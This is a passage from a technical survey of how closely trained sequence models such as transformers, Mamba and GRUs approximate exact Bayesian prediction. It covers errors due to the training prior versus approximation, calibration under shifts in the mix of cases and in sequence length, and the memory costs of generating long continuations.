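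The results do not isolate the effect of depth, because the eight-layer models were also wider, with 26 million parameters compared with about half a million for the two-layer models. Chance in training also affected the results. The two four-layer models trained on 25.6 million sequences had the same design, but one ended with a gap of 0.069 bits and the other with 0.019, so the worse one was not limited by its size alone. For the two-layer models, four times as much training reduced the gap only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits in one run and from 0.096 to 0.082 in the other.

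Even the eight-layer models had a gap of 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 tokens, about ten times their gap after 1,024. Many tables are still plausible that early in the sequence, and Feder and Urbanke think averaging over them is the hardest part of the calculation to imitate. When the table was the same in every sequence, so that a network could store it in its weights, a two-layer network came within 0.009 bits of the Bayes predictor after 1,024 tokens, even with 64 labels.

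### Different priors, different forecasts

If a network imitates the Bayes predictor for its training prior, changing that prior should change its forecasts by a calculable amount. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. On the same 256-flip sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The total losses of the two corresponding Bayes predictors differed by 2.290 bits.

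The effect of the prior is easiest to see when a token appears for the first time, because the sequence has not yet shown what tends to follow it. In one family of Markov chains with 64 tokens, all the transition distributions are random variations on a single unknown distribution, so what followed other tokens is useful evidence. At one setting, after 64 tokens, the Bayes predictor's forecast of what follows a new token was 0.799 bits better than a uniform forecast, and an eight-layer transformer's was 0.793 bits better. In a second family, the transition distributions share no unknown distribution, so the right forecast is uniform. A transformer trained on that family came within about 0.0005 bits of it. Generalising from other tokens is therefore a mistake in the second family but not in the first.

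The prior can also make a predictor worse on particular sources. Feder and Urbanke trained pairs of transformers on the first family, one on ordinary sequences and the other on shuffled ones, from which it could learn token frequencies but not transitions. On sources in this family where token order carries no information, the transformer trained on ordinary sequences did slightly worse than the one trained on shuffled sequences. The Bayes predictor likewise did worse on those sources than a Bayesian predictor that used only frequencies. When order was informative, the transformer trained on ordinary sequences and the Bayes predictor both gained from using it. At one setting, the gain after 64 tokens was 0.262 bits for the Bayes predictor and 0.263 bits for the transformer.

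A network may also have to infer which family a sequence comes from. Feder and Urbanke trained four-layer transformers on an unlabeled mixture of three families, and after four tokens the transformers' gaps were 0.005 and 0.003 bits. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) reports that a small transformer choosing between model classes matched the Bayesian answer's uncertainty to within 0.009 to 0.12 bits, provided it could detect the structure that distinguishes the classes. The paper calls this result exact, but 0.12 bits is too large a gap for that description.

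### When the Bayes predictor is wrong too

So far the test sequences came from the training family. Feder and Urbanke then took transformers trained on 64 labels with a fixed table and, without changing the weights, tested them on sources that the training prior rules out.

In one test, they randomly relabelled the tokens of each source and kept the new labels fixed throughout the sequence. The source was as predictable as before, but the training table no longer split its tokens into two independent chains. The Bayes predictor still assumes two independent chains, so it can only find the best forecast of that form. Let $u_t$ and $v_t$ be the coordinates that the training table assigns to the token at position $t$. As the sequence grows, the Bayes predictor's regret settles at

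$$\underbrace{H(v_{t+1}\mid v_t)+H(u_{t+1}\mid u_t)}_{\text{loss of the best two separate chains}}-\underbrace{H(u_{t+1},v_{t+1}\mid u_t,v_t)}_{\text{randomness of the source}}.$$

The predictive information that two separate chains cannot use was 2.237 bits for one group of sources, and the two-layer transformer's measured regret was 2.309 bits. Most of the difference comes from the finite sequence length rather than approximation error, because 2.237 is the limit for an infinitely long sequence. After 1,024 tokens the Bayes predictor's regret was 2.299 bits, only 0.010 below the transformer's. The source's randomness accounts for about 3.1 bits of loss, and the wrong assumption raised the total to 5.4 bits, close to the 6 bits of a uniform guess.

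In another test, one or both coordinates of the source switched to a new transition matrix after 256 tokens, and nothing in the input marked the change. The Bayes predictor assumes that the matrices never change, so it keeps giving the old evidence full weight.

| Test source | Bayes predictor's regret, bits | Two-layer transformer's regret, bits |
|---|---|---|
| from the training family | 0.062 | 0.066 |
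| relabelled tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| one new matrix | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| two new matrices | 0.417 | 0.416 |

All these figures are for forecasts after 1,024 tokens. By then, a Bayes predictor restarted at the change would have had a regret of about 0.1 bits, even with two new matrices. So truncation would have helped here, because the tokens it would have discarded were misleading.

Because the coordinates are independent, the KL divergence of the joint forecast is the sum of the divergences for each coordinate, so two new matrices should add twice as much regret as one. One new matrix added 0.173 bits to the transformer's regret, so two should add 0.345 bits, and the measured increase was 0.350. Any predictor that treats the coordinates separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so it is evidence that the network kept the two chains apart, but not that it applied Bayes' rule.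 The close agreement in the table is better evidence of imitation. The average KL divergence between the two predictors' forecasts was also below 0.005 bits at the end of every test.

The agreement was weaker earlier in the sequence. With relabelled tokens, the two-layer transformer's regret after 32 tokens was 0.209 bits higher than the Bayes predictor's. With four-layer models, the difference was 0.062 bits.

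### Wrong weights and missing sources

A prior that gives the right sources the wrong weights does limited harm. Jeon and colleagues prove that a Bayesian predictor with such a prior has a total expected extra loss of at most the KL divergence between the right prior and the wrong one. If the coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally common but a predictor gives them prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its expected extra loss is at most 0.74 bits, however many flips it sees.

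If the prior gives the true source no weight, the loss can continue indefinitely. Feder and Urbanke tested the transformer trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 on a coin with a bias of 0.4. The Bayes predictor becomes almost certain that the bias is 0.2 and then loses 0.151 bits per flip. After 256 flips, the transformer's regret was 0.130 bits. The transformer trained on all biases had a regret of only 0.003 bits on the same coin, so the training prior was the main cause of the error.

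The first transformer did better than its Bayes predictor, which is impossible on average within the training family. Outside that family, the difference in loss between the network and the Bayes predictor no longer equals a KL divergence and can be negative. Predicting heads with a probability of about 0.21 instead of 0.20 would be enough to explain the result. This coin typically gives 102 heads in 256 flips, whereas the training coins typically gave 51 or 205, so training hardly constrained the forecast, and the approximation error happened to improve it.

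Such errors can last long after a sudden change in a coin's bias. When the bias was 0.2 for 128 flips and then 0.8, the Bayes predictor's regret was still 0.569 bits after another 128 flips, because the total evidence for the two biases was roughly balanced. The transformer's regret was 0.598 bits. Its training prior included only coins with a fixed bias, so the network would seem slow to update if judged only by its forecasts.

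### The same split for learning from examples

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, develop a general theory of this split for in-context learning, in which a network learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. In their setting, each prompt contains inputs $x$ with noisy values of an unknown function $f$, and the network has to predict $f$ at a new input. For squared error, after a set of examples $D$, the expected error of a network's prediction $M$ is

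$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(M-M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid D)\bigr],$$

where $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the average of $f(x)$ under the exact posterior. If the posterior has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5, a network that answers 2.3 has an expected squared error of 0.09 + 0.5. Better training can remove the 0.09, but only more examples in the prompt can reduce the 0.5. The source's randomness does not appear because the error compares the prediction with $f(x)$ itself, without noise.

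They also bound how fast training closes the gap. For a network that averages $m$ features over the examples, after training on $N$ prompts with $p$ examples each, the gap is at most of the order

$$m^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac{m}{pN}+\frac1N,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the dimension of one example and $\alpha$ measures how smoothly the Bayes prediction depends on the examples. More data shrinks the last two terms but not the first, which depends on the size of the network. Feder and Urbanke's two-layer models fit this pattern qualitatively, since a large gap remained after four times as much training.

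If the prompts come from several types of task, such as linear and nonlinear functions, uncertainty about the type shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, provided each example favours the true type on average. The remaining error is at most the lowest worst-case error that any method designed for that type can achieve. In Wakayama and Suzuki's experiments with two types, a GPT-2-style transformer stayed close to the Bayes predictor and, after a few examples, also came close to a Bayes predictor that was given the type.

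The split holds for any network, but the bound on the gap covers only networks that give every example equal attention, which is reasonable when the order of the examples carries no information. The bound therefore does not cover hidden Markov models, where order matters.

Wakayama and Suzuki also consider new inputs with the same family of functions. They argue that the Bayes predictor remains optimal after this shift, so any loss due to unfamiliar inputs is approximation error. They conclude that the shift affects only the gap to the Bayes predictor, which is slightly too strong because the posterior variance also depends on which inputs appear. Relabelling the tokens changes the task itself and makes the Bayes predictor for the training family wrong, so their result does not apply to that test.

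### Running the diagnosis

The researcher first takes fresh sequences from the training family, computes the Bayes forecast at each position, and averages $\log_2(Q/q)$ at that position for the token that came next. Averages over whole sequences are not enough, as the eight-layer models' larger gap at 256 tokens shows. The researcher then runs both predictors on the inputs where the network fails and compares their forecasts directly, since two different forecasts can have the same loss. If the Bayes predictor makes the same error, the training prior is responsible. If it forecasts well, the approximation is responsible.

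Whether a network's predictions count as Bayesian depends on the prior used for comparison. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that transformers shifted from the memorising to the generalising predictor as the number of linear functions in training grew. Above about 64 functions, the networks' loss on the training functions rose above the minimum, but they did much better than the memorising predictor on new functions. This behaviour is close to Bayesian prediction with a wider prior, although it is labelled non-Bayesian in the paper's title.

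Wurgaft and colleagues measure which of two such predictors a network resembles more. If $d$ is a distance between forecasts, $h$ the network, $M$ the memorising predictor and $G$ the generalising one, their score is

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right).$$

The score is 1 for a network identical to the memorising predictor and 0 for one identical to the generalising predictor. A score of 0.5 can also mean that the network is equally far from both, so the distances need reporting too.

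For many priors, nobody can compute the Bayes forecast. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, which studies networks that learn from synthetic tables of data and then make predictions for real ones. They first chose a simpler prior for which a sampling method can approximate the Bayes forecast. The network's loss was only slightly higher than the sampling method's, and the difference was largest for amounts of data that were rare in training.

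For the priors in actual use, they compare several independently trained networks. If $\bar q$ is the average of $K$ networks' forecasts, then

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,q_k)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\bar q)+\text{gain from averaging}.$$

On data from the training prior, the expected gain is the networks' average loss minus the loss of their averaged forecast, so estimating it does not require $Q$. But the gain reflects only errors that differ between networks. Suppose the Bayes forecast is 0.7. If two networks forecast 0.6 and 0.8, their average error is 0.036 bits, and averaging their forecasts removes all of it. If both instead forecast 0.9, their average error is 0.222 bits, and averaging does not reduce it. Comparing several small networks may therefore miss most of the error if they all fail to infer the same hidden table.

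On real data, even the disagreement is hard to interpret, because it mixes errors left over from training with the effects of unfamiliar tasks. Hülskamp and colleagues point out that the gap between the network and exact Bayesian inference is undefined for tasks the prior cannot generate.

Language models present the same problem on a larger scale. As Agarwal and colleagues note, natural language offers no true posterior to compare a forecast with. Nobody can write down the family of sources behind a training corpus or the prior over its members. Researchers can give a language model sequences from a known artificial source, but the Bayes predictor for that source is built for a known family, which the model has to infer from the prompt. A difference between their predictions could come from the model's prior or from its approximation. Feder and Urbanke predict that on text unlike its training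 data, a language model will keep making the errors its training family implies, however long the prompt. Without a description of that family, nobody can calculate how large those errors should be.

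## When does approximation cause overconfidence, and when does it do no harm?

A predictor can lose information without becoming overconfident. Even if its state merges histories that lead to different futures, the best forecast from that state is still calibrated on the training distribution.

The proof takes two steps. Let $Z$ be the state and let $Y$ be 1 if some event happens next and 0 otherwise. The forecast with the lowest expected log loss is the event's true frequency given the state, $q(Z)=\Pr(Y=1\mid Z)$. Now collect all the cases in which the forecast is $r$, which may come from several different states. In each of those states the event happens with frequency $r$, so it also does in the whole collection:

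$$\Pr(Y=1\mid q(Z)=r)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Pr(Y=1\mid Z)\,\big|\,q(Z)=r\bigr]=r.$$

This can hold even if the state contains nothing useful. For example, a predictor that has no memory and always forecasts the event's long-run frequency is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose two equally common histories share a state, and the event follows the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. The best shared forecast is 0.7, and the event happens in 70% of these cases. But the forecast is too low after the first history and too high after the second. The KL divergences are 0.116 and 0.087 nats, which average 0.102.

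In Feng and Meng's split of the loss, all of this excess loss comes from information that the state discarded. If the readout, the step that turns the state into a forecast, gave 0.8 instead of 0.7, it would add another 0.028 nats. The discarded information also makes the forecast more uncertain. A 0.7 forecast has an entropy of 0.611 nats, while the exact forecasts average 0.509. The difference is again 0.102 nats, so a calibrated predictor's uncertainty rises by exactly the amount of information it has lost.

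Overconfidence therefore needs a further cause. The mix of histories may differ from the mix in training, the network may treat dependent evidence as independent, or its readout may be poor.

### When the mix of histories changes

An exact tracker would distinguish the two histories and forecast 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other, regardless of how common each was. A predictor that merges them gives both the same forecast, which depends on how common each was in training. The table shows what happens if it keeps forecasting 0.7 while the mix of histories changes.

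| Share of cases with the second history | True rate of the event | Loss from merging, nats | Loss from the outdated forecast, nats | Total, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.043 | 0.070 | 0.113 |
| 50%, as in training | 0.70 | 0.102 | 0 | 0.102 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.090 |

When the second history makes up 90% of cases, the predictor is overconfident, since events it gives a 70% chance happen only 54% of the time. The opposite change makes it underconfident. The predictor's total disadvantage against an exact tracker is smallest in the overconfident case, so someone monitoring only that total would think the approximation had improved.

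Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove how large such errors can get when the mix of sources changes. If a predictor's total gap to Bayes over a sequence, averaged over the training mix, is $\eta$, its extra error on a single source with prior weight $w$ can be of order $\eta/w$. For example, a gap of 0.1 bits can mean an extra error of order 100 bits on a source that supplies one training sequence in a thousand.

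Their proof that this can happen uses an opening that is rare in training. Suppose that the tokens are binary and the opening has probability 1/1000. Replacing the next 100 forecasts after it with even odds adds at most one bit of loss per forecast, or at most 0.1 bits in total when averaged over the training mix. If a source always starts with this opening and then follows a fixed pattern, all 100 forecasts are poor. These forecasts are too cautious, but overconfident ones could also keep the average increase within 0.1 bits. A forecast that gives the correct token a probability of only 10% adds at most 3.3 bits, so there could be 30 of them after the opening.

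The damage is limited if no source becomes much more common than it was in training. If no source's share grows by more than a factor of $C$, the predictor's average total KL divergence exceeds that of the Bayes predictor for the new mix by at most

$$\frac{e}{e-1}\,(\log_2 C+C\eta)\ \text{bits}.$$

If every test sequence comes from a family that supplied 0.1% of the training sequences, $C$ is 1,000 and the bound is 174 bits. If the family had supplied 10% of the training sequences, with the same $\eta$, the bound would be about 7 bits. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add training data for important but rare tasks.

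These bounds limit the size of the error but not its direction. No experiment appears to have changed the mix of histories for a trained network and measured its calibration against a known source. Feder and Urbanke's tests outside the training family come closest, but they measure loss rather than calibration, and the errors came mainly from the training prior, not from merging.

### When evidence is counted twice

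Suppose a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a sensor reports it correctly 90% of the time. Two independent reports of 1 raise the probability that the bit is 1 to 0.988. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability should stay at 0.9, so a predictor that treats the reports as independent is overconfident. One-layer Mess3 networks add up separate corrections, and the sum overshoots for a related reason.

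A trained readout can compensate for double counting as long as the dependence between reports stays the same. If half of the second reports in training are unmarked copies of the first, the best forecast after two reports of 1 is 0.94. That forecast is calibrated on the training data, but it becomes overconfident if all second reports are copies and underconfident if none are. Here, too, the mix of cases has changed, while the frequencies of the hidden bit and the accuracy of the sensor have not.

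Dependence between pieces of evidence matters when a language model combines messages from several sources. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three AI agents that share a model family, document collection or tool may supply much less independent information than their number suggests. The paper reports signs that most of the tested models were sensitive to at least some forms of dependence. The models also adopted a source's errors more often when they already considered those wrong answers likely. For small networks trained on a known source, nobody appears to have varied the dependence between pieces of evidence and measured the effect on calibration.

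### When the readout is poor

Training on log loss tends to remove simple readout errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows this with a one-parameter adjustment. Take the set $A$ of all answers to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by $s$, and rescale everything to sum to one. At $s=1$, the slope of the expected loss is

$$\hat p(A)-p(A),$$

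where $\hat p(A)$ is the probability that the model gives to the set and $p(A)$ is the true probability. If the model gives the set 80% and the true figure is 70%, the slope is 0.1, and lowering $s$ slightly would reduce the loss. A network flexible enough to make this adjustment should have learned it in training.

This checks only one threshold. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) proves a broader version, in which a model is calibrated in a given sense if and only if no adjustment from a corresponding family lowers its loss. Similarly, a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to this kind of optimum.

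Both arguments assume that the network is still minimising log loss on the data where its calibration is measured. Training a language model further on other objectives breaks that assumption. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* presents OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, and notes that models can lose this calibration afterwards. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports overconfidence in several further-trained versions of two 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

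Nobody knows the exact beliefs for these models' test questions, so such measurements cannot distinguish a worse readout from a worse internal state. A controlled test would need a network that represents the correct belief about a known source but gives forecasts that are too extreme, and there appears to be no published example of one. The language models that Balcells and colleagues tested come close, since probes could read beliefs from their activations more accurately than their forecasts would suggest. But this gap does not show whether the forecasts were overconfident.

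### When sequences are longer or shorter than in training

*Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports some measurements for changes in length, using transformers trained to estimate many unknown rates at once. The rates all come from one unknown distribution, and the network sees a single random count for each. The exact estimate for any one rate depends on all the counts, because together they provide evidence about the distribution.

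These transformers had no position embeddings, and every position could attend to every other. Attention computes averages, so such a network responds to the proportions of different counts in its input but not to how many counts there are. If the input is duplicated, the network's estimates stay the same, whereas an exact predictor would treat the second copy as new evidence and become more certain.

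Cannella and colleagues derive what this implies for a network that matches the Bayes predictor on $n$ observations and is then given $n_{\text{test}}$. If $G$ is a candidate distribution and $f_G(X_i)$ the probability that it gives to observation $X_i$, the network weighs the candidates by

$$\Pi(G)\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n_{\text{test}}}f_G(X_i)\right)^{n/n_{\text{test}}}.$$

Each observation gets only $n/n_{\text{test}}$ of its proper weight, so the whole input counts as much as $n$ observations, however long it is. For the coin with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, a network trained on 10 flips and shown 52 heads in 100 would give the higher bias a probability of 64%, while exact updating gives 99.6%.

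Cannella and colleagues tested this by comparing the trained transformers' estimates with Bayesian estimates that used different weights. For each combination of training and test length, the closest match used a weight of about $n/n_{\text{test}}$. A transformer trained on 512 observations also made better estimates on longer inputs, but the improvement levelled off for very long ones, as the formula predicts. They infer from these point estimates that the approximation made the networks less certain than they should have been. The result may not carry over to language models, which process their input in order and use information about position.

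By the same reasoning, an input that is too short would get too much weight. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) found an effect in that direction in simulated time series, although its networks had a different design. It trained networks to infer a process's parameters from 1,500 observations, then measured their calibration on 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000. One type of estimator was underconfident at the training length. Shorter series pushed it towards overconfidence, and at 1,000 observations the two errors roughly cancelled, so its stated ranges contained the true parameters about as often as they should. By other measures, though, its estimates were considerably worse than those of a competing method.

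For hidden Markov models, Agarwal and colleagues also trained a version of their filtering network without attention in its top two layers. Its average entropy error was 0.0016 bits at the training length of 20 observations, 0.56 bits at 30 and 1.79 bits at 50. The highest possible entropy for five symbols is 2.32 bits, so the network failed almost completely beyond the training length despite performing well at it. These are absolute errors, so they do not show whether the forecasts were too confident or too cautious.

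### An update can be wrong while its predictions are right

An approximate update can also differ greatly from the exact one without harming predictions. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a source with $K$ hidden states. At each step, the source has probability $q$ of switching to another state, with all other states equally likely. Each state emits numbers from a bell curve with its own mean.

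With two states, the belief is a single number, the log odds $h$ of one state against the other. Each step has two parts. The tracker first lowers its confidence because the source may have switched, and then adds the log odds supplied by the new observation. The exact rule for the first part is

$$F_q(h)=\ln\frac{(1-q)e^{h}+q}{q\,e^{h}+1-q}.$$

Wen and colleagues replace it with

$$G_q(h)=L\tanh\!\left(\frac{(1-2q)\,h}{L}\right),\qquad L=\ln\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

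Both rules keep the log odds between $-L$ and $L$. These limits are correct because the state could still switch even if the current state were known with certainty. With more states, the approximate rule shrinks all the log odds by a common factor, while the exact rule adjusts each state separately.

Their first theorem is that as switches become rarer, the largest difference between the two rules grows without limit, at least in proportion to $L$. Yet at an input where the difference grows this fast ($h=L/2$ with two states), the KL divergence between the resulting beliefs goes to zero.

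| Switch probability | Exact log odds | Approximate log odds | Exact probability of the less likely state | Approximate probability | KL divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3.42 | 3.19 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.0009 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 6.91 | 6.38 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 | 0.00016 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 13.82 | 12.77 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000028 | 0.0000008 |

The log odds under the two rules diverge, but both rules become nearly certain of the same state. For a small difference $\delta$ in log odds at probability $p$, the KL divergence is about $p(1-p)\delta^2/2$, which is tiny when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. At even odds, the difference of 1.05 in the last row would give a KL divergence of 0.13 nats, about 160,000 times the divergence in that row.

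Some probabilities can be inaccurate even as the KL divergence approaches zero. In the last row, the approximation gives the less likely state almost three times its exact probability, and this ratio also grows without limit. The error hardly affects the average log loss, but it would matter to someone using the belief to estimate the risk of a rare failure.

The second theorem covers whole sequences. Both trackers start with equal probabilities and read the same observations for a number of steps proportional to $-\ln q$. As switches become rarer, the expected KL divergence between their beliefs at the end goes to zero. The sequence is long enough for the evidence to identify the hidden state but short enough that a switch is unlikely, so both trackers usually become confident in the correct state. The remaining sequences can have large errors, but never more than $2L$, and they become rare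 fast enough that their contribution to the expected divergence also goes to zero.

### Simulations with 2, 4 and 8 states

Wen and colleagues simulated 4,096 sequences for each number of states and each of five values of $L$ from 8 to 128. The distance between the trackers' log odds grew with $L$, while the KL divergence shrank. The last column uses the slopes they fitted for $L$ from 32 to 128.

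| Hidden states | Distance between the trackers at $L=128$ | Reduction in KL divergence from $L=32$ to $L=128$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | about 4 million times |
| 4 | 94 | about 13 times |
| 8 | 112 | about 2.3 times |

The predictions converge much more slowly with eight states than with two. Switches are also so rare that the simulations do not test whether the approximate tracker recovers when the hidden state changes. With two states, $L=32$ means about one switch in 80 trillion steps, and none of the sequences with $L$ of 32 or more contained a switch. The researchers also chose these three cases after running a wider set, in which four of five configurations showed both trends clearly and one, with eight unevenly spaced states, did not.

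### Trained networks on short and long sequences

The theorems concern a hand-written rule, so Wen and colleagues also trained networks with about 20,000 parameters on the two-state source, at six switch probabilities from 1/8 to 1/256. They scored each network on a scale where 0 is the KL divergence of a restricted state-space model whose state is a single number, and 1 is that of the hand-written rule. A score of at least 0.5 means that the network's KL divergence was at least halfway from the restricted model's to the rule's. The scores below are for networks that learned only from observations, on sequences of at most eight steps.

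| Switch probability | Mamba, two blocks | GRU, a gated recurrent network | Network with a finite window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | −1.59 | 0.61 | −2.75 |
| 1/16 | −0.09 | 1.00 | −1.17 |
| 1/32 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 0.04 |
| 1/64 | 1.14 | 1.18 | 0.68 |
| 1/128 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 0.74 |
| 1/256 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 0.87 |

The two-block Mamba closed at least half the gap at four of the six settings. The researchers had decided in advance to require five, so they do not claim that the result transfers to trained networks. The worst scores overstate the problem, because the whole gap at a switch probability of 1/8 is only 0.0015 nats. When the networks learned from the exact predictions instead, every type of network passed at all six settings.

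The ranking changed when the researchers tested the same networks on sequences of up to 2,048 steps. Among the networks trained on observations, the GRU passed at four settings, the two-block Mamba at two and a one-block Mamba at none. Among those trained on exact predictions, the GRU passed at all six settings and both Mambas at none, although these Mambas had done better than the hand-written rule on short sequences.

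Four hand-written trackers suggest what can go wrong on long sequences. The table gives their KL divergence from the exact forecast at a switch probability of 1/256.

| Tracker | After 7 steps, nats | After 2,048 steps, nats |
|---|---|---|
| smooth ceiling on confidence (the rule $G_q$) | 0.0060 | 0.0064 |
| hard ceiling on confidence | 0.0013 | 0.0014 |
| old evidence fades, no ceiling | 0.079 | 5.53 |
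| old evidence never fades | 0.084 | 14.54 |

Without a ceiling, a tracker becomes badly overconfident. In these runs, each observation adds 2 to the log odds of the true state on average. During a long stretch in one state, the tracker with fading evidence approaches log odds of 256, while the exact tracker never exceeds 5.5. If the state switches when each tracker is near its maximum, the tracker with fading evidence needs about 88 observations to return to even odds, while the exact tracker needs about three. At the end of the long sequences, the tracker with fading evidence favoured the wrong state 18% of the time. In most of those cases, the exact tracker assigned the true state a probability of at least 15/16.

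Short training sequences provide little signal for learning a ceiling on confidence. At a switch probability of 1/256, fewer than 3% of seven-step sequences contain a switch. This could explain why the Mambas failed on long sequences, but the KL divergence does not distinguish overconfidence from other errors. Wen and colleagues planned to measure calibration error but did not.

Wen and colleagues note that the theorems fix the number of states before letting switches become rare, and that the guarantees may weaken as that number grows or as the states' means move closer together. The theorems also require symmetric switching and observations that are single numbers drawn from bell curves. The hard ceiling did better than the smooth one at a switch probability of 1/256 and worse at 1/8, so the smooth ceiling is not special. Wen and colleagues present their result as a counterexample to the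 idea that a large internal error must harm predictions. They leave open when such an error must raise the loss, and they have not proved that a tracker without a ceiling must keep failing on long sequences as switches become rarer.

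## How do small errors build up over a long continuation?

So far, the source has supplied the tokens the network forecasts. When a language model generates text, it samples each token from its own forecast, then reads that token as input for the next forecast. Feng and Meng compare the memory a predictor needs to generate the future this way with the memory it needs to answer a question about the future from its current state.

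In one example, a predictor for the alarm source can store only 17 evenly spaced beliefs between 0.2 and 0.8. After ten observations, its belief that the source is in the high-alarm regime is 0.7625, while the exact belief is 0.780. To find the probability that the next tokens are all alarms, it can calculate that probability for each regime and average the two, weighted by its belief, which uses the rounded belief only once.

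If the predictor generates the tokens instead, it gives an alarm a probability of 0.710. After sampling an alarm, it updates its belief to 0.780 and rounds it back to 0.7625, a small error it repeats with every alarm. Its next forecast is still 0.710, although the exact forecast has risen to about 0.725.

| Alarms in a row | Probability calculated from the current belief | Probability of generating them one by one |
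|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% too low | 2% too low |
| 10 | 2% too low | 19% too low |
| 100 | 2% too low | 89% too low |

### Why a question needs little memory

Feng and Meng prove that about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits are enough to answer every question about the future, however distant, to within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. The theorem covers known hidden Markov models in which every transition between hidden states has positive probability.

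The predicted probability of an event is an average of its probabilities under the individual hidden states, weighted by the belief. So if no weight is off by more than 10%, the prediction cannot be off by more than 10% either, even for a rare or distant event.

The other part shows that rounding errors stay small while the predictor observes. For the alarm source, an exact update shrinks the difference between two beliefs' log odds to at most 60% of its previous size. If each rounding adds at most $\eta$, the error $e_t$ satisfies

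$$e_{t+1}\le 0.6\,e_t+\eta,$$

so it never exceeds $2.5\,\eta$. Rounding the log odds to within 0.04 therefore keeps every answer within about 10%. Halving the permitted error takes roughly one more bit.

### Why generation needs more

To study generation, Feng and Meng consider machines whose state depends only on the starting state and the tokens emitted so far. They measure the KL divergence between the true and generated distributions over whole continuations. By the chain rule, this divergence is the sum of the one-step divergences, each averaged over continuations drawn from the true distribution.

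A machine with $K$ states can make at most $K$ different forecasts at any step, while the exact forecasts take many more values. Let $\mathcal{D}_K$ be the smallest possible mean squared distance between the exact forecast and the nearest of $K$ fixed ones. A standard inequality then gives

$$\text{total KL over } T \text{ tokens}\ \ge\ 2T\,\mathcal{D}_K.$$

With three states, $\mathcal{D}_3$ for the alarm source is at least 0.00122, so the total over 100 tokens is at least 0.24 nats. The effect of old errors fades, but the total still grows because every step adds a new error.

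For sources with two hidden states, $\mathcal{D}_K$ falls no faster than a power of $K$, so keeping the total below $\varepsilon$ takes a number of bits proportional to $\log(T/\varepsilon)$. Rounding the belief to a precision of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/T}$ is enough, because the KL divergence grows with the square of a small error. Giving every possible continuation nearly the right probability is a stricter requirement and takes a precision of about $\varepsilon/T$.

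| Task for the alarm source, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ | States proved necessary | States proved sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Answer any question | 6 | 29 |
| Generate 100 tokens, limited total KL | 4 | 51 |
| Generate 10,000 tokens, limited total KL | 11 | 183 |
| Generate 100 tokens, every continuation accurate | 6 | 257 |
| Generate 10,000 tokens, every continuation accurate | 11 | 3,139 |

The necessary numbers for generation are all below 29, so these counts do not prove that generation needs more memory at these lengths. The theorem guarantees that the required memory grows with length, but for this source only by about 0.065 bits per doubling of $T$. The construction for total KL uses half a bit per doubling.

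In the simulations, the average total KL after 4,096 tokens was 1.71 nats with 17 stored beliefs, 0.016 with 65 and 0.0036 with 257. In each case, it grew in proportion to length. Adding the two beliefs approached under endless alarms and endless quiet to the stored set almost removed the error on the all-alarm sequence, but the average total still grew linearly.

### Two ways to avoid the cost

A generator can avoid the dependence on length by using its approximate belief only once, to make a private random choice of regime. If the belief is 0.7625, it picks the high-alarm regime with that probability and then simulates the source, including its changes of regime. With this method, 31 states are enough for continuations of any length from the alarm source. Starting from the same 17 stored beliefs, it had a total KL of 0.0005 nats after 4,096 tokens, compared with 1.71 nats.

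This requires a state that keeps random choices the output does not reveal. An ordinary recurrent language model lacks such a state, because its sampling affects later steps only through the emitted token. Feng and Meng show that a machine can get the same effect by writing its hidden regime as extra symbols that the reader never sees. Hidden reasoning could in principle do the same for a language model, if the model used it to commit to one possibility and simulated the consequences correctly.

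The other way is to set an error limit per token. Perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, is a per-token measure. If each token may add $a$ nats of error, the total allowed error grows with length, and about $\log(1/a)$ bits are enough for a continuation of any length. The generator with 17 beliefs loses only 0.0004 nats per token, which would hardly show in a comparison of perplexities. A per-token limit is reasonable when each error does little harm, but less so for a long calculation that one error can spoil.

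### Keeping a count up to date

Updating a quantity can also take far more memory than storing it. Feng and Meng's example is the count of 1s among the last $n$ bits of a sequence in which each new bit is a noisy copy of the one $n$ steps earlier. The count determines the probability that the next $n$ bits will all be 1. If 51% of the copies are correct, forecasting just the next bit needs almost no memory, because always forecasting even odds adds only 0.0002 nats per bit to the loss.

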